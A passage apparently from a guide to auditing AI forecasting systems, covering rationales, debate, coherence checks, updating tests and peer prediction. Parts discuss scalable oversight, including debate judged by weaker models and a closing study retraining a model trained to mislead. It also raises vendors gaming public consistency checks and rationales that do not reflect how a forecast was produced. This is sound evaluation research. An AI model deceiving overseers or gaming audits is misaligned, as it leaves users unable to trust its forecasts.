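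A product well below 7% isn't necessarily a contradiction, because colds could also halve by another route, such as a lasting change in people's habits. If the product is 4% and all the other routes together add 3%, the total is 7%.

A match between the total and the product of the parts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model produced both. If its estimates for vaccines are too pessimistic, the total and the parts will both be too low. A match also doesn't show that the rationale is faithful, since the system could have taken its 7% forecast from the record of past health campaigns and still given answers about the steps that multiply to 7%.

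Very different sets of answers can also produce the same total. Answers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 7.5%, and so do answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. If a popular spray raised the last figure, the chance of wide enough use, to 0.8, the total would rise to 12% with the first set and 24% with the second. To a funder who knows of such a spray, this difference matters more than whether the total matches.

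Splitting the question into three or four steps is usually enough. With more steps, small errors in the probabilities compound. Across ten steps, estimating each at 77% instead of 85% lowers the product from 20% to 7%.

### Human rationales

People can't always tell how they reached a number either. Wang cites a classic 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, for the point that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements.

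In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied how forecasters in tournaments used comparison classes, sets of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. Asked whether North Korea would soon launch a missile, one forecaster speculated about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, while another drew on past cases, noting that the last launch of that kind was in 2017. In one season, forecasters ticked a box to report whether they had used a comparison class. Their reports had a correlation of only 0.29 with a text classifier's ratings of their written rationales. Some of that gap comes from classifier error, since the classifier's ratings had a correlation of just 0.52 with those of human readers. But the classifier's ratings were more strongly correlated with forecasters' accuracy (0.33) than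 the forecasters' own reports were (0.15).

A rationale can contain information about a forecast's accuracy even if its author can't accurately report how they reached the forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the IARPA tournament for sixty features of good and bad reasoning, then combined these into one score. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Better forecasts tended to come with rationales that fitted the stated probability, relied on facts and paid attention to timing. Rationales that showed gut feeling, oversimplification or extreme confidence tended to come with worse forecasts.

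A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, partly because single outcomes are noisy. The combined score was still the best available predictor of a single forecast's accuracy, slightly ahead of the forecaster's past accuracy, though past accuracy was clearly better for judging forecasters. The score was also much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted rationales into nine groups by score, accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 Brier points between the lowest group and the third lowest, but by only 0.02 across the top three.

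Human raters did worse on a subset of the same rationales, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.23 for the combined score. They favored long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the raters were given only the text. GPT-4o was also given the probability, so its scores could reflect whether the probability was extreme or didn't fit the reasons. In a later dataset, readers' ratings did slightly better than the combined score on single forecasts, 0.19 against 0.16.

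People wrote all of these rationales, and we may learn less from the same features in a machine's rationale. A person who looks up a base rate has made an effort that careless forecasters skip, but a developer can get a base rate into every rationale by adding a line to the system's instructions. A mismatch between the number and the reasons is probably a bad sign in either case. The cold rationale has no obvious mismatch, but it lacks a proper comparison class. It mentions fifty years of failed vaccine work but not how often health projects this ambitious have met their targets.

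### Whether a rationale counts as an explanation

Wang argues that accurate predictions and plausible reasons aren't enough to explain a decision. Wang's standard requires researchers to state what their account is supposed to track and find evidence suited to it. They also have to show that a weaker system, such as one that receives the decision and then makes up reasons for it, would fail the same test. For example, a model might explain someone's choice between gambles by their fear of losses. The researchers could then describe the same payoffs as gains instead of losses and see whether the person's choices change as the explanation implies. Success would support the explanation only for the kinds of decision they tested.

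This standard is easier to meet for a forecaster's account of itself than for a person's account of a choice, because the forecaster's account has to match only the system, not something in a person's head, and a user can rerun the system many times with different evidence. The faithfulness tests in the previous section supply the kind of evidence Wang asks for, and the one with observers found a little of it. That is some reason to think that rationales in general reflect something about the system, but not enough to trust any particular one.

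Human reports are unreliable too, but Wang points out that psychologists already treat them as data that need checking, so it isn't unfair to require the same of machines. The tournament results support this argument, but they also suggest that a rationale can fail Wang's standard and still be useful evidence about whether to trust the forecast. Nobody had shown that the forecasters' rationales explained their forecasts, yet the rationales helped to identify the bad ones.

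### What explanations do to readers

A fluent rationale may discourage readers from making the effort to check its claims. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues among the evidence that a person working with an AI often does no better than the stronger of the two would alone. They also tested which kinds of information help people catch an AI's mistakes.

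In one experiment, students solved visual puzzles with help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. The 20 students who saw its answers with a written explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors (about 13 of 80), while the 20 who saw its answers with a probability for every option corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). The difference across all the groups that had AI help just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

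Even if the difference is real, the explanations may not have caused it. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised vision model, so the two groups worked with different AIs. A list of probabilities also shows the AI's second choice, which helps when its first choice is wrong.

On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, students who saw the AI's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. The students who saw explanations were also the most likely to accept its correct answers. The probabilities were less informative here because the AI was often almost certain when it was wrong.

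An LSAT question, like a forecast, comes with a verbal argument, but it also contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find the faulty step in an explanation and work out the right answer. A reader of the cold rationale might notice the double-counted delay but still couldn't work out whether the right number was 7% or 12%. So explanations may help readers find errors in a rationale's logic without helping them tell whether its number is wrong.

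*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against documents. Explanations sped up the work without lowering overall accuracy, but they increased reliance on the AI, which was associated with missing more of its errors. Showing people the relevant passages also saved time, but it reduced reliance. Someone in a hurry should therefore probably read the passages behind the key claims before reading the rationale's interpretation of them.

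### Using other models as critics

Another AI system can do much of the checking. In the simplest arrangement, it reads the rationale and lists errors for a person to confirm. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge with less knowledge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each debater can win by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge should only have to settle the points in dispute instead of the whole question.

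Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate improves judgment on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for a true statement and one for a false one. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer, and an ordinary rationale is closer to that than to a debate.

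Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues summarise, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such advantage.

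The questions in all these experiments had right answers, so the researchers could count how often the judges chose them. The judge of a forecast has no such answer to check against. In a debate about whether colds will halve by 2040, the "no" side should win, but that verdict is as consistent with a forecast of 2% as with one of 20%. If the debaters defended 4% and 12% instead, the same evidence might support both numbers almost equally well, and even the outcome in 2040 would barely help show which was better. Debate looks more promising for claims inside the rationale. For example, the judge can look up whether the roadmap's date already allows for regulatory approval.

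In recent trials on forecasting questions, models have read one another's forecasts and reasons and then revised their own, a milder exercise than debate. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 Metaculus questions, scored by log loss, which is lower when a forecast gave more probability to what actually happened. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed one another's work from the same information, the group's loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. This was the only significant result in four comparisons, with a p-value of 0.017. A standard correction for four tests would require 0.0125, so the gain may not be real. Three copies of one model did slightly worse after the review, though this could also be chance.

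Critics built on the same model as the forecaster are likely to share its mistakes, and using different models only partly solves this. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. By the calculation used earlier for correlated questions, ten critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7. Discussion can also make a panel less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, a minority gave up its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

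Giving the models different evidence seems to help. InfoDelphi, which Li, Tao and colleagues built, shows every agent the same half of the documents and divides the rest among them. The agents then exchange arguments and documents but not probabilities. InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than the best competing method's on one set of questions and 18% better on another. The 18% is the fairer figure because the researchers had tuned the system's final adjustment on the first set. When every agent received all the documents, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared.

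For the cold forecast, the funder could use a model from a different developer as a critic. The critic would get the rationale and some of the sources, but not the 7%, and be asked for specific errors and the passage that proves each one. A person then checks the passages. To test the critic, the funder can plant errors in a copy of the rationale, for example by changing a trial's result or the date on the roadmap. If the critic finds eight of ten planted errors and raises two false alarms, the funder can use that record to judge how far to trust it. But this test can't show whether the critic would notice that 7% should have been 12%, because planting that error would require knowing the right number.

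## Auditing forecasts before any outcome is known

Suppose a system forecasts a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and, in a separate session, a 9% chance that they will halve by 2035. If both questions count a halving at any time before the deadline, the 2040 probability should be at least as high as the 2035 one, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. An auditor can find mistakes like this without waiting for 2040 or reading a rationale, by comparing the system's answers to related questions on the same day. Auditors can also track forecasts for many questions over time and check whether they move more or less than they should.

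### Asking related questions

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For the cold forecast, the main checks are:

- A claim and its negation. The probabilities that colds halve and that they don't must add up to 100%.
- Paraphrases. "Halve" and "fall by at least 50%" must get the same probability.
- Deadlines and thresholds. A halving by 2030 can't be likelier than one by 2035, and a fall of a half can't be likelier than a fall of a quarter.
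- Conjunctions. "An effective spray goes on sale and colds halve" can't be likelier than either part alone.
- Conditionals. If an effective spray has a 30% chance, and colds have a 20% chance of halving with it and 1% without it, the overall forecast must be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

The conditional check resembles multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a rationale, except that the auditor picks the events. The auditor has to word each negation carefully so that it covers every way the original event could fail to occur. For example, if the original question counts only a halving in official statistics, its negation has to include the case in which nobody collects adequate statistics.

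No system is perfectly coherent, so the auditor also needs to measure how bad a violation is. Suppose a system gives 0.6 to an event A and 0.5 to not-A. Its squared errors add up to 0.41 if A happens (0.4² + 0.5²) and 0.61 if it doesn't (0.6² + 0.5²). With coherent forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45, the totals would be 0.405 and 0.605. The original pair therefore has a guaranteed loss of 0.005 compared with the coherent pair. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total by e²/2 whatever happens. Philosophers call the betting version of this a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

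The guarantee covers only the total. If A's true probability is 0.6, the system's forecast for A was already right, so the correction makes it worse and the whole gain comes from the other forecast.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a logarithmic score instead, and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, the profit is

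−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

They count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about what forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 produce. The same ten-point discrepancy produces a larger profit near 0 or 1, such as about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. The threshold is still too lenient for a forecast like the one about colds. A system that gave 7% to a halving and 88% to no halving would pass, with a profit of 0.007, although the second answer implies a 12% chance of a halving.

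### What the checks have found

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks for systems whose answers people can't verify. It started with chess, where programs already play far better than people. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela Chess Zero's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one game, Leela recommended a move for Black and then, after the move was played, cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to 0%. So a system can be much better than any human on average and still make errors that a beginner could spot.

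They also tested two language models on forecasting questions. The table gives the share of checks with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule (two conditional probabilities) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness between runs explained less than a fifth of the paraphrase violations. GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. That could be right, but the Bayes' rule results aren't comparable with the others. The researchers took the square root of the discrepancy in Bayes' rule, so a gap of 0.04 counted as a strong violation, while a negation pair had to be off by 0.2.

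Paleka and colleagues then asked whether coherent forecasters are also accurate. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that they had generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. From these they built sets of related questions for ten checks. Each model answered every question separately, and most models answered 5,000 sets. The researchers then compared each forecaster's guaranteed loss with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate:

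| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Much of the relationship in the combined figures may exist only because better models do better at everything, since the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure of incoherence had stronger correlations than the exam, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check looks like the best single choice, though it was the best of ten checks in a study of only a few forecasters. The negation check is the easiest to run, but it was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions.

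There is some newer evidence that coherence and accuracy go together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on one-day forecasts of share prices. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's incoherent forecasts varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of the models on these two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Guaranteed profit clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for Brier scores. An auditor comparing vendors might therefore get a clear ranking from coherence long before accuracy provides one, although a ranking based on one-day share prices may not hold for forecasts about 2040.

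Newer models are more coherent in some settings than in others. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks that Paleka and colleagues gave it. A year later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported excellent results for most models, but only across the possible outcomes of a single event, which the models could probably see side by side. For separate questions, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still lists incoherence among the main weaknesses of forecasting systems that search for their own evidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast cut guaranteed losses by 75% on conjunctions and by 15% overall, but made the model worse on negation checks.

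### Following forecasts over time

A rational forecaster can't predict which way its forecast will change next. If it expects its forecast to be 12% next month, its forecast should be 12% today. This rule can be tested because it limits how much a forecast should move.

Call the sum of the squared changes in a forecast its movement, and call p(1 − p) its uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. The proof is short. Let p be today's forecast and p′ the next one. Because p′ is equal to p on average,

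E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty comes to the same thing:

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p².

Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole series of forecasts.

A forecast that goes 0.30, 0.50, 0.35, 0.55, 0.40 has squared changes of 0.04, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.0225, so its movement is 0.125. Despite all this movement, uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), has risen by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24, instead of falling.

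That looks like overreaction, but a single path doesn't prove it, because news sometimes does go back and forth. The equality holds on average over all the ways events could have gone, and this may have been one of the bumpier ones. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.30 has an expected movement of 0.21 by the time the question resolves. Since movement is never negative, it can reach twenty times that amount, 4.2, in at most 5% of cases. By this rough bound, a single path would need movement above 4.2 to count as evidence against the forecaster. A path with little movement is even weaker evidence. The forecast that a minister will survive the year may rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps that add up to hardly any movement, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong.

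Over many questions, the average movement in the forecasts should roughly equal the average fall in uncertainty. Suppose an auditor follows 100 unrelated questions through four updates each, and finds an average movement of 0.060 per question and an average fall in uncertainty of 0.030. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, its standard error is 0.012, so the average difference of 0.030 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. That would be fairly strong evidence that the system's forecasts move too much, even if none of the questions had resolved. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this test only when the total movement across all the questions is at least 3, and here it is 6.

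When the test was applied to 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much. An algorithm's estimates of each team's chances during baseball games moved 7% too little. Those estimates were still well calibrated, so this test can reveal faults that a calibration check misses.

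### What is known about AI updating

Two studies have run tests like this on language models, with opposite results. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) gave six models questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Another model read the reasoning and rated how likely the forecaster seemed to think the event was at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, high starting forecasts tended to rise and low ones to fall. The average effect on forecasting questions was 0.037 per step, so the gap between two forecasts that started 50 points apart would widen by about 1.9 points with each step. Setups with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

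In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five newer models choose laboratory experiments and see the results. All five overreacted to new data, and their first update was about three times as large as later ones. This may not conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, who looked at reasoning without new outside evidence. A model could become more confident in its first guess as it reasons and still overreact to news. Neither study tracked an AI forecaster's probabilities for real events as news came in, so a buyer would have to run that test.

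The main risk is mistaking noise between runs for overreaction. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, noise adds 2σ² to the expected excess at every update. With the three-point deviation assumed earlier for the cold forecast, that is 0.0018 per update, or about 0.094 over a year of weekly reruns. A rational forecaster who starts at 7% should expect its squared changes to total only 0.065 between now and 2040. The simplest remedy is to run the system twice on the same day and subtract the average squared difference between the two runs, which estimates 2σ².

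Noise pushes consecutive changes in a forecast in opposite directions, and Akke and colleagues use this pattern to estimate the noise from the forecasts themselves. On a simulated rational forecaster, their correction reduced a false excess from 0.024 to −0.001. But a real overreaction that reverses a week later leaves the same pattern, so rerunning the forecaster on the same day is a safer way to estimate the noise. The auditor should also keep the uncorrected figure, because the noise, whatever its cause, harms anyone who acts on a single run.

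An average excess near zero can also hide two opposite errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people and markets overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and an AI forecaster could do the same. To check, the auditor can compare ordinary weeks with weeks when trial results or an election are due. The auditor has to sort the weeks by what was scheduled, not by what news arrived, because the expected excess is guaranteed to be zero only for groups that could have been chosen before the forecast changed.

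A system that sees its previous answer may instead update too slowly. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who are reluctant to move far from their last forecast and so settle on a compromise. If the evidence justifies going from 0.30 to 0.50, such a forecaster might say 0.40 this week and 0.50 the next, which halves the movement (the sum of squared changes) from 0.04 to 0.02. Repeated changes in the same direction are a sign of this reluctance.

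### Passing without being right

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. It also passes the updating test, because its forecasts never move and its uncertainty never falls. A system could put the chance that colds will halve at 7% or at 20% and be coherent either way. So a failed check is informative, but a forecaster that passes still needs some evidence of accuracy, such as scores on short-term questions or, for distant ones, early indicators and peer forecasts.

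A vendor can also make forecasts coherent by arithmetic. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that generated related questions, calculated which coherent forecasts would exploit the inconsistencies among its answers, and returned those forecasts. It did better on the consistency checks it corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a similar correction to a model's judgements of true and false statements raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of opposites and lowered it by 3.3 points on paraphrases. Making two answers agree can make the better one less accurate when the model is close to guessing.

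Other adjustments break coherence. The AIA Forecaster's formula for pushing forecasts away from 50% would turn forecasts of one third for each of three candidates into 23% each, for a total of 69%. A negation check would miss this because the formula treats an event and its opposite symmetrically. With FutureSearch's 3% minimum, forty candidates in separate yes/no questions would instead total at least 120%. An audit should therefore include questions with several mutually exclusive answers, and cover the final forecasts as well as the raw ones.

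A system can most easily look coherent when it is given related questions together. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both at once, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a method that improved both coherence and accuracy by reconciling related forecasts, using the reasoning behind them as well as the numbers. But once a system has reconciled its answers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that it understands the subject.

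The auditor should put each question to a separate session, with memory and any cross-question step turned off. All sessions should use the same saved sources, so that fresh news can't explain a difference between forecasts, and the related questions should be mixed with unrelated ones in random order. The auditor should also keep some checks secret from the vendor, because developers can train on public ones. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which are a convenient start. Searching deliberately for failures, by taking the worst violations and trying variations on them, also helps. In the chess tests, a search of this kind found up to nine times as many serious errors as random sampling.

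### A schedule

This schedule would suit an organisation that relies on one system for important decisions. The costs assume $8 a run, the same as for the cold forecast.

| When | What to run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before adopting a system, and after each new version | 50 sets of five related questions, one run each | $2,000 |
| With each important forecast | The question, its negation, a paraphrase, an earlier deadline and a later one, four runs each | $160 |
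| Every month | 100 open questions on unrelated subjects, two runs each | $1,600 |
| Every six months | The updating test on the monthly forecasts, and new secret checks | No extra runs |

The monthly questions should be ones whose forecasts are likely to change more than the forecast about colds. Questions like that one add only 0.065 each, so about 46 of them would have to be followed to the end to reach the recommended total of 3.

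With four runs per question and a standard deviation of three points between runs, the sum of the average forecasts for a question and its negation has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A sum below 96% or above 104% is therefore probably more than noise. The funder should first check that the two questions really are opposites, then ask whether it would make the same decision at both of the probabilities the answers imply. If those are 7% and 12% and the project is worth funding at both, the funder can resolve the inconsistency later. If the project is worth funding only at 12%, the system hasn't yet given the funder a usable forecast.

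## Scoring forecasts that take years to resolve

Coherence checks don't measure accuracy, so researchers have also tried to score long-range forecasts before they resolve, using events that resolve sooner, other forecasters' answers, or an imperfect substitute for the outcome.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is a nearer event that bears on the long-range question. The forecaster gives its probability in advance and commits to how each result would change the long-range forecast. Suppose the indicator is a trial, reporting by 2030, in which a nasal spray prevents at least half of all colds. The system gives the trial an 80% chance of succeeding if colds are going to halve by 2040, and a 20% chance if they aren't. (These figures are invented.) Starting from 7%,

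P(trial succeeds) = 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.2 = 24.2%

P(colds halve, given success) = 0.056 / 0.242 = 23.1%

P(colds halve, given failure) = 0.014 / 0.758 = 1.8%

In 2030 the funder can give the 24% a Brier score and check whether the long-range forecast moved as predicted. The second check needs care because other news will have arrived by then. If the forecast has already drifted up to 12%, a successful trial should raise it above 23%. It's therefore better to record the predicted change in terms of the odds, which here should quadruple if the trial succeeds and fall to a quarter of their previous value if it fails. The funder can then ask for a forecast just before the result and another just after. The vendor will probably have replaced the model by 2030, in which case the check applies to its successor.

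Neither check fully tests the 7% forecast. A system that put the chance of colds halving at 20% could also give the trial a 24% chance of success, if it put the trial's chances at 50% when colds will halve and 17.5% when they won't. The two systems would get the same score in 2030, even though their forecasts for 2040 differ by a factor of three. The link between the trial and the halving is itself a forecast, and nobody can test it early. A system might quadruple its odds on schedule, as promised, when the trial justified only doubling them.

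Adding indicators helps, but less when they are correlated. By the calculation used earlier for correlated questions, twenty indicators with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much information as three independent ones, and events in one field of medicine could easily be that closely related.

The choice of indicators also matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to choose them systematically. The long-range question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would change their forecast a lot. A conditional tree is a chain of such events, with the change in the forecast marked at each branch. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria.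 Eight superforecasters then gave each event a probability and estimated how their forecast of the extinction risk would change if the event happened and if it didn't.

The team rated each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove, on average. A question gets a low rating if it asks about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the main comparison rated higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

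The figure of nine could be far off, because it comes from only eight forecasters, some of whom gave snap judgements. The ratings also record how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030 whether the forecasters update as they expected to. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone make similar commitments now, with a pair of conditional questions for each of four indicators.

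Even the best indicator, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best from the websites removed 0.28%. My invented trial would remove about 13% by the p(1 − p) measure from the previous section, or 21% by a logarithmic one, so a real indicator for colds may well be less informative to the funder than the example suggests.

Different forecasters also need different indicators. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the events that would most change the minds of people worried about AI were mainly about alignment research, while sceptics would be swayed more by lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. One cold forecast may likewise depend on biology and another on adoption, so the funder should ask each system for its own indicators. An indicator is most useful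 for comparing two systems when they give it very different probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Three years of results therefore gave no clear reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the rest of the century.

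### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some questions have no useful indicators, and some, such as what would have happened under a different policy, never resolve. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question properly, the best way to predict that group's answer is to do the same research.

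But forecasters could also match one another with little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all build careful models and arrive at 500 million. In each case, anyone who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize. Careful work becomes the only stable choice if all three know that at least one of them will always do it, and expect careful work to lead to the same number.

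To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID cases and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second, the reciprocal group, competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87.

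So the chance to match a good panel motivated people about as well as the chance to be right, at least for their central estimates. On a second measure, which also included their high and low estimates, the accuracy group did better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). The experiment tested effort on questions that resolved within a month, so it doesn't show that closeness to a panel measures accuracy on questions where the panel has no track record. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect COVID deaths. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the recommendations based on them hold up in hindsight, but nobody observed the same pandemic without those policies.

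The biggest problem with reciprocal scoring for an AI forecaster is that it penalizes the system for knowing more than the panel. If the panel's forecast is 7% and a system has found good reasons for 20%, its squared distance from the panel is 0.0169, while a system that guesses 7% gets a perfect score. Karger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one person finds an obscure article and ignores it because the other team won't have seen it. They suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team probably will have seen it. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem when the system has better judgement rather than more information, so a system that is already more accurate than the panel could get a worse reciprocal score as it improves.

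### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a person's report for helping to predict someone else's. Suppose two reviewers look at different data on a nasal spray. Half of such sprays work, and a reviewer's data look promising for 80% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. If the first reviewer reports "promising", the organiser can calculate a 66% chance that the second will too. If the first reports "unpromising", the chance is 41%. The organiser scores this forecast against the second reviewer's report, using the Brier score. A first reviewer who saw promising data but reports the opposite should expect a score about 0.064 worse than for an honest report, which is the square of the difference between 66% and 41%.

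This works only if the second reviewer is honest. If the second always says "promising", the first scores best by saying it too. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments in which people settled into dishonest patterns like this more often than honest ones. The original method also requires the organiser to know figures like the 80% and 30% in advance.

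Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets around that by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, suppose 30% of a panel say that an effective spray will be on sale by 2030, but the panel predicted on average that only 15% would. Then "yes" earns ln(30/15) = 0.69 and "no" earns ln(70/85) = −0.19, even though most of the panel answered "no". The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who has seen good reasons for "yes" will expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the panel does, and so will expect "yes" to beat the panel's prediction. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

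*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model was to give its answer, first without help and then after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. A model can score well even when it disagrees with the other, because a well-informed answer can help the expert predict a weaker model's mistakes.

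Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to mislead, and retrained it using these peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Language models used as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, which is promising for using weaker models to oversee stronger ones.

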